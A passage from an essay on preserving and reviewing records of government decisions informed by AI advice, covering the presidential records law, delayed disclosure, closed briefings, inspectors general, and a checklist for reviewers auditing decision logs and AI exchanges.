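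John Bellinger, the National Security Council's legal adviser under George W. Bush, gave KJZZ a more practical reason for keeping records. He and his colleagues sometimes requested President Clinton's papers to learn what Clinton had discussed with foreign leaders, because there was often no other account. Michael Edney, another veteran of Bush's National Security Council, thinks the 1978 act goes too far but that Congress could probably pass a more thoughtful law.

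Both sides in this dispute can overlook that a document can be kept without being published. In November 2026 the Justice Department withheld its legal memo on accepting a jet from Qatar, citing presidential communications privilege, which protects confidential advice to the president, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. Whether or not that decision was right, the memo still exists, so a court can order its release or a later administration can publish it. The fear that advisers will hold back justifies delaying disclosure, but destroying the record would also keep the advice from the next president and the courts.

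The argument about candor applies differently to AI. A chatbot will not become more guarded because archivists save its answers, but a leader might avoid asking a basic question if historians will read it. Keeping the leader's questions from outsiders for a long time would reduce that worry. But if the leader cites an answer in the meeting, the exchange becomes part of the advice, and investigators should be able to see it with the rest of the record.

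For secret material, the recorder can keep a plain index beside the full record. From an entry such as "2:10, AI estimate of flag state's reaction, two pages, secret", a reviewer would learn that a document exists and whom to ask for it, without seeing the estimate. Without the index, a reviewer can't know whether anyone has withheld something.

### When outsiders get to look

Delayed release protects candor best but is slow. Under the 1978 act, the public can start requesting most records five years after a president leaves office, and the president can restrict some categories, including confidential advice, for up to twelve. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so records of a decision he made in January 2026 could start to open in January 2034, and restricted ones could stay closed until 2041. Classified papers can take longer. The records will help historians, but they will come too late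 for voters to act on the decision or for anyone to easily repair the process that produced it.

Closed briefings to legislators can take place within days, but the legislators may not understand what they hear. In July 2003, after a secret briefing on the government's surveillance program, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because he could not consult staff or lawyers, he felt unable to evaluate the program, let alone endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. A legislator who hears that an AI rated a ship as hostile will be in the same position unless a cleared technical aide also attends and can read the exchange with the AI. Otherwise, officials can later claim that Congress knew about the rating.

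Independent investigators can read the papers and compare witnesses' accounts. The inspector general took about eight months to investigate the Signal chat, far less time than the Chilcot inquiry spent on Iraq. But inspectors general work within the government they examine, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. A public inquiry is more independent once it starts, but in Britain ministers decide whether to hold one and what it may examine.

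These forms of review work best in sequence. A few legislators from both parties, with their technical aide, could see the index and the AI exchange within a week of the operation. An inspector or an inquiry could get the full record if someone died, if the AI's claim proved false, or if the legislators asked. The rest of the record would open to the public on a fixed date. The law should set these triggers in advance, because a government that has just made a serious mistake is badly placed to decide whether to investigate it.

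### A reviewer's checklist

1. Get the log before interviewing anyone, and compare it with phone and door records.
2. Find the minute when the decider chose, and list who was present then.
3. Read the AI exchange from the first question, and ask about any gaps or missing attempts.
4. Take each AI claim that the decider relied on, and find a person who had seen the evidence behind it.
5. Follow one objection from the person who raised it to the reply. If the log has no objections, ask the most junior participant and someone who was left out.
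6. Ask whether anyone used a private phone, a personal chatbot account or disappearing messages, and who holds the copies now.
7. List what the government withheld, who decided to withhold it, and when that decision expires.
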